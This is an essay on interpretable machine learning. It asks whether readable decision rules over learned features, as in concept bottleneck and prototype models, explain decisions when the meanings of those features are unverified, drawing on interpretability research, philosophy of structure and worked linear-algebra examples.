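# Decision Rules and Feature Meanings: Which Carries the Explanation in a Partly Interpretable Model

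## Readable decision rules on learned features

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models whose decisions people can follow. Standard examples are a short list of if-then rules, a points sheet for a patient's risk factors, and a linear formula with a handful of weights. These work well on records whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. An image has only pixels, and a doctor can't learn anything about a knee from the brightness of one pixel. Engineers therefore train a deep network (many layers of simple arithmetic, with millions of adjustable numbers) to turn the pixels into quantities that are useful for reasoning. A person can check any single step of that arithmetic without understanding what the whole network does.

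Many models that their makers present as interpretable use a deep network to compute some quantities and a short rule to turn them into a decision. Anyone can read the rule, but researchers disagree about how much of the decision it explains.

A partly interpretable model of this kind has a backbone and a head. The backbone is a deep network that turns the raw input x, say the pixels of an X-ray, into a list of numbers, c = g(x). Each number is a feature. The head, the last part of the model, combines the features into a decision, y = h(c), so the decision depends on the X-ray only through c. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the same composition as f(g(x)). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) divides it at the same place, into a concept encoder and a classifier head.

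### Where the head gets its features

The simplest design keeps the backbone and replaces only the head. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) took trained networks, froze everything below the last layer and refitted that layer with the elastic net, a form of regression that minimises prediction error plus a penalty on the weights β, λ[(1 − α)/2 · ‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]. The absolute-value term ‖β‖₁ pushes most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the ordinary head uses 2,048 features for each category, while a sparse head uses 20 to 30. The sparse head they chose to study had an accuracy of 72.24%, compared with 74.03% for the original. The features have no names, so Wong and colleagues examined them afterwards with synthetic pictures that activate a feature as strongly as possible and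 with LIME, which they used to mark the image regions or words to which a feature responds.

In a concept bottleneck model, designers choose the feature names before training. Koh and colleagues trained one on knee X-rays labelled with a four-level grade of osteoarthritis, which the model had to predict, and with radiologists' grades for ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The method resizes one layer of the network to one unit per concept and penalises each unit for departing from its human annotation. Designers can train the head on the true annotations, train it on the backbone's predicted scores, or train both parts together, in which case the model's version of a concept can shift to serve the final prediction. The jointly trained model was at least as accurate on the X-rays as an ordinary network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against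 0.441. If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" is an artefact, they can overwrite its score and see what the head then predicts.

A prototype network decides by comparing its input with stored examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built one to identify bird species. Its backbone reduces a photograph to a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one per patch. The model also holds ten prototype vectors per species. During training, each prototype is replaced with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of its species, so it corresponds to a picture. For a new photograph, the model finds the distance d from each prototype to the closest patch and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The similarity is large when d is small. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the similarities. On one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow,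 the similarity was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, lists three reasons people consider them interpretable: the decision layer is a simple linear model, it uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can inspect the linear layer, but whether a high similarity means what the pictures suggest depends on d, a distance between vectors that only the backbone produces.

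The newest of the four designs takes its features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent another model's activations with a few active units. People or language models then name the units. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, train one on the output of an already trained backbone. Their loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the units' total activation, so that few units are active for any image. For each unit, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and ask for a short description.

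They do not connect those units to the head, because a concept name, they write, "is only a hypothesis" about what a unit does and is hard to validate. They have the language model label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, train a new layer on those labels to score the concepts, and fit a sparse linear head on top. The result is a concept bottleneck model with machine-labeled concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also runs a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder. Language models propose names from the top-scoring images and then grade the proposals, giving high grades only to names that describe something visible, discriminate between classes and do not describe shortcuts such as the background.

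In all four designs the number comes out of the backbone and the name comes from somewhere else.

### A knee X-ray model

Consider an invented model in the style of Koh and colleagues, cut down to two concepts:

score = 2.0 × "bone spurs" + 1.5 × "joint narrowing" − 1.8

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the model predicts severe arthritis when the score is above zero. If the backbone outputs 0.8 for bone spurs and 0.4 for joint narrowing, the score is 2 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.4 − 1.8 = 0.4, so the model predicts severe arthritis. Had the bone spur feature been 0.5, the score would have been −0.2 and the prediction would have changed. A reader can also work out what holds for every patient. A bone spur feature above 0.9 is always enough for a prediction of severe arthritis, and narrowing without spurs never is, because even its maximum of 1 gives a score of −0.3. This invented head is easier to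 read than the one Koh and colleagues used for knees, which was a small three-layer network. They used a single linear layer only for their bird task.

All of that is certain, and it would stay true if the two labels were "A" and "B". But the reader has to trust that the number beside "bone spurs" goes up when the film shows spurs and stays low when it does not, that the spurs themselves cause the rise, and that the same will hold at the next hospital. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a case where such trust would have been misplaced. A network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which marks the type of X-ray machine and has no medical content. If the knee model's bone spur feature responded to such a mark, the arithmetic above would still be correct, but a doctor who told the patient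 "it's because of your bone spurs" would be wrong.

Decision logic is how the head combines its features, here using the weights 2.0 and 1.5, the constant, and the threshold at zero. Feature semantics is what a feature stands for in the input or the world, as opposed to the label beside it. The explanatory burden is what a person still has to find out to answer "why this decision?". In the knee model, the decision logic adds almost nothing to this burden because it fits on one line of text.

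Features can make a model hard to understand even when no deep network is involved. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a year's work with social workers and social scientists on a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The model was a linear regression over more than 400 features that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the details of the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those on food aid, seemed to the screeners unrelated to the risk. People had chosen all of these features by hand and written them in ordinary words, so learned features with guessed names would presumably cause more confusion and distrust.

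*xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing patients' diagnosis codes, warns that even linear regression can be hard to interpret when its inputs lack clear meaning. This problem is easy to overlook. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that 49 claimed to produce them, but only 18 of those 49 concretely defined what an interpretable feature is.

A shorter rule does make a model's behaviour somewhat easier to predict. Wong and colleagues showed crowdworkers five features from the head for one unnamed category, with their weights and pictures of what activates them, and asked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that category. The workers chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the ordinary dense head, where guessing gives 33%. That is a real gain, but the workers had pictures as well as weights,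 so it reflects a short rule plus some help with what the features mean. Visualisations from standard vision networks are often hard to interpret, so the main paper shows ones from networks that had gone through adversarial training (training on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes), whose features tend to look more familiar to people.

### Kinds of opacity

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine object to treating linear models and rule lists as inherently transparent. They argue that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease, for example, may find a decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, since neither helps explain the mechanism.

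Facchini and Termine distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity means that a person cannot locate the parts of a system that matter or tell what role they play, because a company hides them, the person lacks the training, or the system is too complex. Link opacity arises in science when a model of some phenomenon gives researchers too little information about its causes, mechanisms or laws. Koh and colleagues give an example, though they do not use the term. If swelling goes along with arthritis, a swelling score can be useful in a bottleneck model even though swelling does not cause arthritis, so nobody should treat the model's weights as a theory of the disease. Semantic opacity concerns meaning and takes two forms: content opacity, when a person cannot say what the information in a model stands for, and inferential opacity, when a person cannot make sense of the steps by which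 the model manipulates that information.

Under this scheme, the head of the knee model has almost no inferential opacity, and the backbone has a lot of access opacity. The content opacity of the two features is unknown, because a feature's label is not evidence of what its value tracks.

Facchini and Termine hold that the three forms are logically independent, meaning that none can be defined in terms of another, and none is necessary or sufficient for another. They add that one form can still cause another, and that limited access to a learned model may produce semantic opacity. Given logical independence, the fact that nobody can follow the backbone does not imply that nobody can know what its outputs mean. Plenty of people know what a thermometer measures without knowing how it does so. But logical independence leaves open whether anyone can in practice establish what a deep network's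 features mean without being able to follow the computation behind them.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define semantic opacity relative to the user: a model is semantically opaque to a user if its decisions rest on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. They also call the concept layer of a bottleneck model semantically transparent. This seems hasty, because a user may understand the words "bone spurs" while the model's score for that concept tracks something else.

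*Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same first author on time series models, reduces the scheme to two terms. Structural opacity is being unable to follow how a model computes its output, and semantic opacity is being unable to say what the quantities in the computation mean. The paper calls the two orthogonal and illustrates this with an engineer who monitors industrial equipment. If a model represents temperature, thermal stress and wear accurately but relates them through a dense neural network, the engineer can inspect each value but cannot tell how one influenced another. If the model is instead a linear system that respects the known physical constraints but runs on vectors unrelated to anything the engineer can name, the engineer can follow the equation but learns nothing about the machine.

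They therefore require a fix to meet two conditions, one on the variables and one on the mechanisms that relate them. The condition on variables is that, given the observed data, the model's variable must equal the expert's concept with probability 1, and they concede that verifying perfect alignment is intractable in general. A formula like the one for the knee can visibly satisfy the condition on mechanisms, but it cannot by itself show whether the condition on variables holds.

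Actual models exist in all four combinations. Rudin gives a clear example of a readable rule over understood features, a rule list that the program CORELS learned from Florida court data. The list uses only inputs that a clerk can look up, and it predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

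| | Features understood | Features not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule readable** | Short rule list over age, sex and prior offences, from Rudin | Sparse linear head on unnamed deep features, from Wong and colleagues |
| **Rule not readable** | Boosted decision trees or random forests over the same kind of record, which Rudin sets against simpler models | Ordinary deep network from pixels to answer, the comparison model of Koh and colleagues |

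The place of concept bottleneck models, prototype networks and sparse autoencoder bottlenecks in the table depends on whether their features are named correctly. Their designers aim for the top left, but a model with wrong names belongs at the top right, even though its head and formula are the same. Wrong names don't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that concept bottleneck models can be highly accurate even with irrelevant or random concepts because of leakage, which is information that a concept score carries beyond the concept it is named after.

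Readability is more a matter of degree than the rows suggest. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) object that many concept models use a black-box network as the head. A person can then change one concept score and see how the answer changes for one patient, but cannot establish how the model behaves for all patients. Their model instead learns a rulebook. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, and the model applies that rule exactly to the concept scores.

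Debot and colleagues also prove that this design can reproduce any yes-or-no classifier with just three rules: "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". For any combination of concepts, at least one of these rules gives the wanted answer, so the selector can decide every case by choosing the rule. They acknowledge that the selector would then be a stand-in for the answer, and they train the rules to resemble the concept patterns to which the model applies them. Still, the proof shows that every rule in a model can be readable while an unreadable network makes the decisions by choosing among them. The knee formula does not have this problem because it applies the same weights to every patient.

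### Two starting points

The dispute over models of this kind goes back to two positions, and each has some trouble with the three-part model.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He distinguishes several senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He notes that decomposability requires individually interpretable inputs, "disqualifying some models with highly engineered or anonymous features". He is also wary of relying on weights, even when the inputs are easy to understand. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether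 the model also has features for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

Lipton's condition places different demands on the knee model depending on what counts as the model. If the model is only the head, its inputs are the two features, and meeting the condition requires saying what each of them stands for. If the model is the whole of h(g(x)), the condition also covers every parameter and calculation in the backbone, and no current deep network would satisfy it. Defenders of the knee model will prefer the narrower reading, while critics will prefer the broader one. Lipton wrote about models in general and does not choose between them.

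Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of training a black box and then fitting a second model to explain it. The second model cannot match the black box perfectly, she argues, because if it did it would equal the original, and nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. She adds that the supposed loss of accuracy is often a myth. On the Florida data, the three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 factors.

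The argument is strongest for structured data with "naturally meaningful features", which supplies most of Rudin's evidence. She extends it to images, which don't come with such features, and uses the prototype network as her example. She is right that the network's weighted similarities explain its actual computation, and the same is true of the knee formula, where the model really does multiply by 2.0 and 1.5. But the meaning of "prior offences" came with the court records, whereas an image model's backbone has to produce whatever meaning its features have. A rule on learned features is still automatically faithful to the computation, but someone has to show that the features are meaningful.

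It is unclear whether a readable rule explains a decision when nobody has checked what its features mean. Checking them may amount to interpreting the backbone, which the readable rule was meant to make unnecessary.

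## What a rule says once its labels are removed

Replacing the label "bone spurs" with "A" doesn't change the arithmetic of the knee formula. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, built a general argument on facts of this kind in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He disputes the common view that models based on logic, probability or causation are easy to interpret and neural networks are not.

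Wentworth's example is a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The graph looks very easy to understand. Wentworth argues against this impression as follows:

1. The mathematics of the graph does not depend on the words. The same graph and code could describe someone's sleep, with the season influencing room temperature and exercise, both of these influencing sleep quality, and sleep quality influencing the next day's productivity.
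2. So anyone can replace "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings, and the model keeps the same content.
3. Interpretability is about connecting the symbols inside a model to things in the world.
4. The graph with random strings makes no such connection, and the graph with English words only seems to. To check that a node labelled "tree" robustly tracks trees is as hard as to check it for a neuron.

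Wentworth concludes that such graphs are no more interpretable than neural networks. The networks even have an advantage, because their nodes have no labels to make people think they know what a node means.

The post calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language popular in early AI research. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976, when he criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his advice that a researcher who has named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* applies the same test to a program that stores the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND.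 If random symbols replaced the English words, nobody could tell whether the entry was about happiness or hamburgers.

Some programs pass McDermott's test, though. A reader can still see that a routine sorts lists when it is named G0034. Renaming removes only what the name suggested and leaves the structure, and the structure of the knee formula still shows much of what the formula does.

### The knee formula without its words

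With the words gone, the formula reads: score = 2.0 × A + 1.5 × B − 1.8, with a prediction of severe arthritis above zero. The patient has A = 0.8 and B = 0.4, which gives a score of 0.4. A reader with no idea what A and B stand for can still work out:

- How much each feature contributed. A added 1.6 to the score and B added 0.6, so A counted most. That ranking takes zero as the starting point. If typical patients had A = 0.7 and B = 0.1, then A would explain only 0.2 of this patient's difference from them and B would explain 0.45. The reader needs data to make this second comparison, but still no labels.
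- The direction of each effect. Raising either feature always raises the score.
- Which features the head ignores. Here it ignores everything except A and B. The sparse heads that Wong and colleagues fitted ignore nearly all of the backbone's features for any given category.
- What a change would do. If B stays put, the prediction flips once A falls to 0.6. If A stays put, it flips once B falls to about 0.13. A rise of 0.3 in A makes up for a fall of 0.4 in B.

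Anyone can check these facts by hand, and the weights and trade-offs are the same for every patient. Reading a deep network's weights does not reveal similar facts about it.

Once the label "bone spurs" is replaced with A, the reader can't tell what on the film made A come out at 0.8, and so can't check the score against the film. A radiologist therefore has no grounds to overwrite the score, as they could if it were labelled "bone spurs". The reader also can't check the rule's weights against medical knowledge. Any radiologist would be alarmed by a negative weight on bone spurs, but would have no reason to question the same weight on A.

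Even the list of features the head ignores doesn't show which properties of the film the model ignores. The head uses only A and B, but the model may still respond to many other properties, because the backbone can mix any of them into A.

### Testing the argument

The mathematics of a finished model doesn't depend on its labels, but a label can also record where a number came from. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that in older systems the labels usually come from simple procedures, such as reading "season" from a calendar or "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Anyone who doubts the "sprinkler" label can check the sensor. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that variables in hand-written programs also drift from what they supposedly represent, and that this causes many ordinary bugs. The knee features are learned, though, and Wentworth agreed that the problem is much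 more severe in a learned system than in a hand-written one of the same size.

However, Koh and colleagues trained the bone spur unit on radiologists' grades, so its label reflects how it was trained. Swapping the columns of grades before training would have produced a different backbone, whereas swapping the labels afterwards changes nothing. The training is therefore some evidence of what the unit tracks, even though the word alone is not. A name that a language model proposes for an already trained unit lacks this evidence because the name played no part in the training.

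Wentworth's definition of interpretability is more open to dispute. Another commenter distinguished "white-boxing", which means finding out how a model's components interact to produce its output, from "grounding", which means making sure the labels correspond to things in the world that people would describe in the same words. On this view, decision trees are much easier to white-box than neural networks, but the two differ less in how easy they are to ground. The distinction is close to the one between structural and semantic opacity. A third commenter gave an example of white-boxing without grounding. Someone reading unlabelled code could notice that one part computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a library function without knowing what the signal was.

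If white-boxing counts as interpretability, Wentworth's conclusion is too strong, and Wentworth grants that a causal graph does "some nontrivial work". The weaker conclusion that a readable rule still needs grounding holds under either definition. Even this is a serious problem for a doctor who wants to offer the knee formula to a patient as an explanation.

The discussion includes a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. One participant called it interpretable because anyone can foresee that it will fail in autumn. Another replied that it is not interpretable as a tree detector, since it doesn't reliably track trees. It seems best to say that the detector is perfectly interpretable but has the wrong name. A reader can correct "tree" to "green pixels" because the detector is only a few lines of code. Someone who suspects that "bone spurs" is the wrong name can't find the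 right one by reading the deep network that computes the feature.

Several commenters thought the post's title went too far. One reply on the discussion page compares two hypothetical unlabeled models of the same task, one with five parameters and the other with 5,000. The smaller one is obviously more interpretable. If the models instead had a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, presumably nobody could interpret either.

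This reply is right about whole models, and it applies to grounding as well as white-boxing, because someone has to find meanings for a handful of quantities instead of thousands. But it supports the knee model less than it first appears to. The model's head has three numbers, but its backbone has millions. A concept bottleneck model keeps nearly all of the ordinary network it replaces, so the two have about the same number of parameters in total.

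### Why short rules are readable

The best case for the bare rule comes from *ML interpretability*, in which the philosopher Räz (2024) sets out to explain why people find simple models interpretable. He concentrates on what he calls functional interpretability, which means understanding what the function computed by a model does. He sets aside how the model computes that function and whether the model captures anything in the world.

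Räz finds four properties that make linear models interpretable in this sense. The function has a simple geometrical form, a flat plane over the space of inputs. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts. The inputs' contributions add up without interacting. A given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so knowing how the model behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves at every other.

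A decision tree, by contrast, divides the space of inputs into boxes and gives one answer in each, so a reader can't infer its answer in one box from its answer in another. People can follow a tree only while it is small, because then a short series of yes-or-no splits describes the boxes. Räz therefore doubts that interpretability is a single property. He treats it as a matter of degree, which generally falls as a model gains inputs, parts, interactions between inputs and more complicated curves. Deep networks do badly in all of these respects.

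None of this mentions what an input means. By Räz's standard, the formula with "A" and "B" is exactly as interpretable as the formula with "bone spurs" and "joint narrowing". He also argues that understanding why a model behaves as it does, in relation to the world, requires some grasp of how it behaves, and that people who want to challenge a prediction first need to know what the model predicts. If he is right, the bare rule provides something that any fuller explanation would need, and that good feature names would not provide if the head were unreadable.

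But Räz writes about functions of a model's inputs, and the input to the knee model is a film. Only the head has the four properties. Raising A by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score for every patient, while brightening a patch of pixels might raise A on one film and lower it on another. Someone who knows the formula still can't predict the result for a new film without running the backbone. If they also knew that A tracked bone spurs, they could make a decent guess by looking at the film. So a reader who doesn't know what the features mean is missing part of what the model does, as well as how it relates to the world.

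Räz largely accepts Lipton's worry about engineered features but sets it aside as a question about how models relate to the world. This is reasonable when the inputs are columns in a table, but less so with a learned backbone, which constructs the features and makes up most of the model.

### Whether structure can replace the labels

Perhaps a reader could recover the labels from the structure. In the sprinkler graph, one node influences all the others and nothing influences it, so it can't represent the slipperiness of the sidewalk. In the knee formula, A counts towards severe arthritis, so it is unlikely to mean "healthy cartilage". Each additional relation rules out more candidates, and enough relations might leave only one sensible reading.

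Philosophers argued over a similar idea in the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world, that is, how things are related and not what they are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in a review, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). His objection rests on a theorem that *Is Structure Not Enough?* sets out. For any structure one likes, any collection of things with the right number of members has a system of relations with that structure.

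The theorem makes sense once we recall that a relation, in mathematics, is just a set of pairs. For example, "Some relation puts these three stones in order" is true of any three stones, because anyone can write down the pairs (first, second), (first, third) and (second, third) and call that a relation. "Heavier than puts these stones in order" is informative, but without the words "heavier than" we learn only that there are three stones.

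The same trick works on the knee formula. Suppose someone claims only that *there are* two properties of films, A and B, such that the prediction is "severe" whenever 2.0 × A + 1.5 × B exceeds 1.8. Even if the predictions were assigned by coin toss, we could set A to 1 for every film that got "severe" and 0 for the rest, and set B to 0 throughout. The sum would be 2.0 for the "severe" films and 0 for the others, so the formula would fit perfectly. The claim is therefore true of any set of predictions and gives no information about knees. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) makes the general objection to scientific theories that replace their terms for unobservable things with "there are some relations such that". Once such a theory fits the observations, it adds little beyond the number of unobservable things.

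Research on neural networks has produced a very similar result. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of showing that a network implements some algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the variables. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. It also reports maps that matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The match was 100%, although the models could not do the task. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but that restriction is an assumption about how networks store information and doesn't come from the structure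 of the algorithm.

Newman's objection can be answered for the actual knee model, because its A is the number that this particular backbone computes from this particular film. Anyone can run the backbone on a thousand films and record the values, so nobody is free to choose A to fit the predictions. The causal link to the film adds a constraint that the formula lacked.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe how such links can give an internal variable its meaning. Their example is a small circuit that receives two pairs of pictures and determines whether the relation within one pair (same or different) also holds within the other. If the inputs for the second pair represent faces, the variable that compares them represents something like "those two faces have the same expression". On their account, a variable represents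 a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the variable can misrepresent the property.

The bare knee formula shows that the head uses A, but not whether A carries information about bone spurs. That depends on how A varies from film to film. Without a label, there is also no standard by which a value of A could be wrong. The circuit is a much easier case because it has seven variables and its inputs already have meanings. The knee backbone starts from pixels, and a bone spur, the patient's age or a mark from a portable machine could each raise A.

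*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same three conditions and admits that it is not entirely clear whether anyone can match activations to features of the world. It tries to ease this doubt by adapting an old argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. If the knee model succeeded on new patients, that would be a reason to think that A tracks something real, but much weaker evidence that A tracks bone spurs.

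So the causal links narrow down the meaning of A, but the extra information comes from the backbone and the films. Russell's defenders have faced the same difficulty. Smithson (2017) notes in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* that a common complaint about replies to Newman is that they "give up the spirit" of the original position. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, discusses two philosophers who added phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the bare structure, and argues that their solution effectively requires a limit on which properties and relations count, which they had rejected. A limit like that would help with the knee. If A has to be something that a radiologist can see on a film, then "belongs to the pile marked severe" doesn't qualify. But the limit comes from radiology, and the formula can't supply it.

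The bare rule is still informative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, structural knowledge means knowing only that some suitable relations exist, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. On the second, it means knowing one definite structure. That is far from trivial, since it tells us how the objects are related, though not which objects they are. The second reading fits the relabelled formula well. The numbers 2.0, 1.5 and 1.8 are definite facts about how this head treats the outputs of this backbone, and they could have been different.

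### The "why" that a bare rule can answer

Geiger and colleagues adopt a common philosophical account in which explaining an event means finding what made a difference to it, and so being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, the bare formula explains why the head gave "severe" for these two numbers. A was 0.8, and with B unchanged, an A of 0.6 or less would have given the other answer. An engineer tracing a fault needs answers like this, and so does an auditor checking whether the head treated two patients the same way.

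A doctor who asks "why severe?" wants to know whether the prediction would have been different if the knee had no bone spurs. The formula narrows this to whether the same knee without spurs would have produced an A of 0.6 or less, assuming that B stayed the same. That is real progress, and an ordinary deep network offers nothing like it. But the answer depends entirely on the backbone and can't be determined from the rule. The label "bone spurs" beside the 0.8 makes it easy to assume that the answer is yes. High accuracy doesn't confirm this, because concept models can predict well even when their concept names are random.

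## Accurate readable rules over meaningless features

A concept bottleneck model can predict well with random concept names because a linear head requires very little of its features. In many recent models, the concept scores are weighted sums of the backbone's outputs f(x), written W_c f(x). The head then rates each category by a weighted sum of those scores, giving W_f W_c f(x). A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the whole calculation equals W f(x), where W = W_f W_c, and a single layer with no concepts would give the same answers.

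### Two layers that collapse into one

Suppose the backbone outputs only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the best linear rule for spotting a cat is 3a₁ − a₂. Someone now inserts two concepts chosen without any thought of cats:

"magistrate" = a₁ + 2a₂

"military" = 2a₁ + a₂

The head needs weights u and v that make u × "magistrate" + v × "military" equal to 3a₁ − a₂ for every photograph. Matching the coefficients of a₁ and a₂ gives u + 2v = 3 and 2u + v = −1, so u = −5/3 and v = 7/3. For a photograph with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the original rule gives 5. The "magistrate" score is 4 and the "military" score is 5, so the new rule gives −5/3 × 4 + 7/3 × 5, which is also 5. The new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, and its head is a readable formula in which a higher "military" score counts toward "cat" and a higher "magistrate" score counts against it.

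Almost any two concepts would have worked. The exception is a pair where one is a multiple of the other, such as a₁ + 2a₂ and 2a₁ + 4a₂, because the head then effectively has only one concept.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* calls this the linearity problem and concludes that such a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its concepts at all. That is slightly too strong, because it's true only if there are enough different concepts. With "magistrate" alone, the head could produce only multiples of a₁ + 2a₂. But real models often have plenty of concepts, and the paper's experiments show the effect clearly.

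The task was to classify ImageNet100 photographs into 100 categories. One set of concepts consisted of 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "gsankm", and another came from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. A model trained to match images with text rated how similar each photograph was to each string or term, and the concept layer learned to reproduce those ratings from the backbone's output. The linear model was more than 85% accurate with either set, compared with 87.96% in its standard form and 91.30% for a linear classifier placed directly on the backbone. The backbone outputs 2,048 numbers per image, fewer than the 2,500 strings, so the head had more than enough combinations to choose from.

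Each gibberish feature in this experiment is a fixed weighted sum of the backbone's outputs, which already separate the categories well. The feature therefore varies with what is in the picture and is not noise, but it has no connection to its name.

### How many random concepts a head needs

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how quickly the problem grows with the number of concepts. They start with any linear rule on the backbone's d outputs, with weights w. They then draw a concept layer of k concepts at random, each weight from a standard normal distribution, and fit the best possible linear head on top. Let E(k) be the mean squared difference between the original rule and its copy, averaged over random draws of the concept layer. Then

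E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the variance of the backbone's output along the direction where it varies most. The bound decreases linearly as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as backbone outputs.

The cat example shows where the factor 1 − k/d comes from. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The rule 3a₁ − a₂ has ‖w‖² = 3² + 1² = 10. A head that can use only "magistrate" has a squared error of 9.8, while one that can use only "military", which happens to point in a more useful direction, has an error of 5. The average over all possible directions is also 5, half of ‖w‖², which matches the formula for one concept and two outputs. With two concepts, the error is zero.

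*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that using far fewer concepts than the backbone has outputs, which may number in the hundreds or thousands, may not be enough of a safeguard. A backbone's outputs usually don't vary freely in all d directions. If they stay within a smaller space of dimension m, a head may need only about m random concepts.

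Their exact result makes three assumptions:

1. The backbone's outputs lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace.
2. The original classifier is linear up to a final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Its weights are W_g.
3. The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix for K concepts, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

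A head can then recover the original predictions exactly. It first undoes σ, which leaves Pa, or PUz. The matrix PU has K rows and only m columns, and because P is random, its columns are independent with probability 1. That means that the K equations determine the m unknowns in z, and the pseudoinverse (PU)† solves for them. Multiplying by U gives back the backbone's output:

a = U(PU)† σ⁻¹(c)

The head applies W_g to this and has the original classifier again. The number d never enters into the condition on K.

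In the cat example, suppose a₁ is always twice a₂, so every photograph has outputs of the form (2z, z). The "magistrate" score is then 2z + 2z = 4z and the cat score is 3 × 2z − z = 5z, so the head can compute the cat score from "magistrate" alone by multiplying by 5/4. For the photograph with outputs 2 and 1, that gives 5/4 × 4 = 5. A single concept fails only if it is a multiple of a₁ − 2a₂, which is zero on all these photographs, and a randomly drawn concept has zero probability of being such a multiple.

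Real outputs are unlikely to lie in a perfectly flat subspace. For curved ones, Schmalwasser and colleagues use an earlier theorem on random projections of smooth surfaces. It says that distances between points survive approximately if the number of concepts is large enough, and the number required grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. More strongly curved surfaces need more concepts. This version worries me less in the case of readable rules than the flat one does, 

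because recovering the outputs from a curved surface generally takes a flexible nonlinear head, which would not be readable. The flat version with no σ needs only a linear head.

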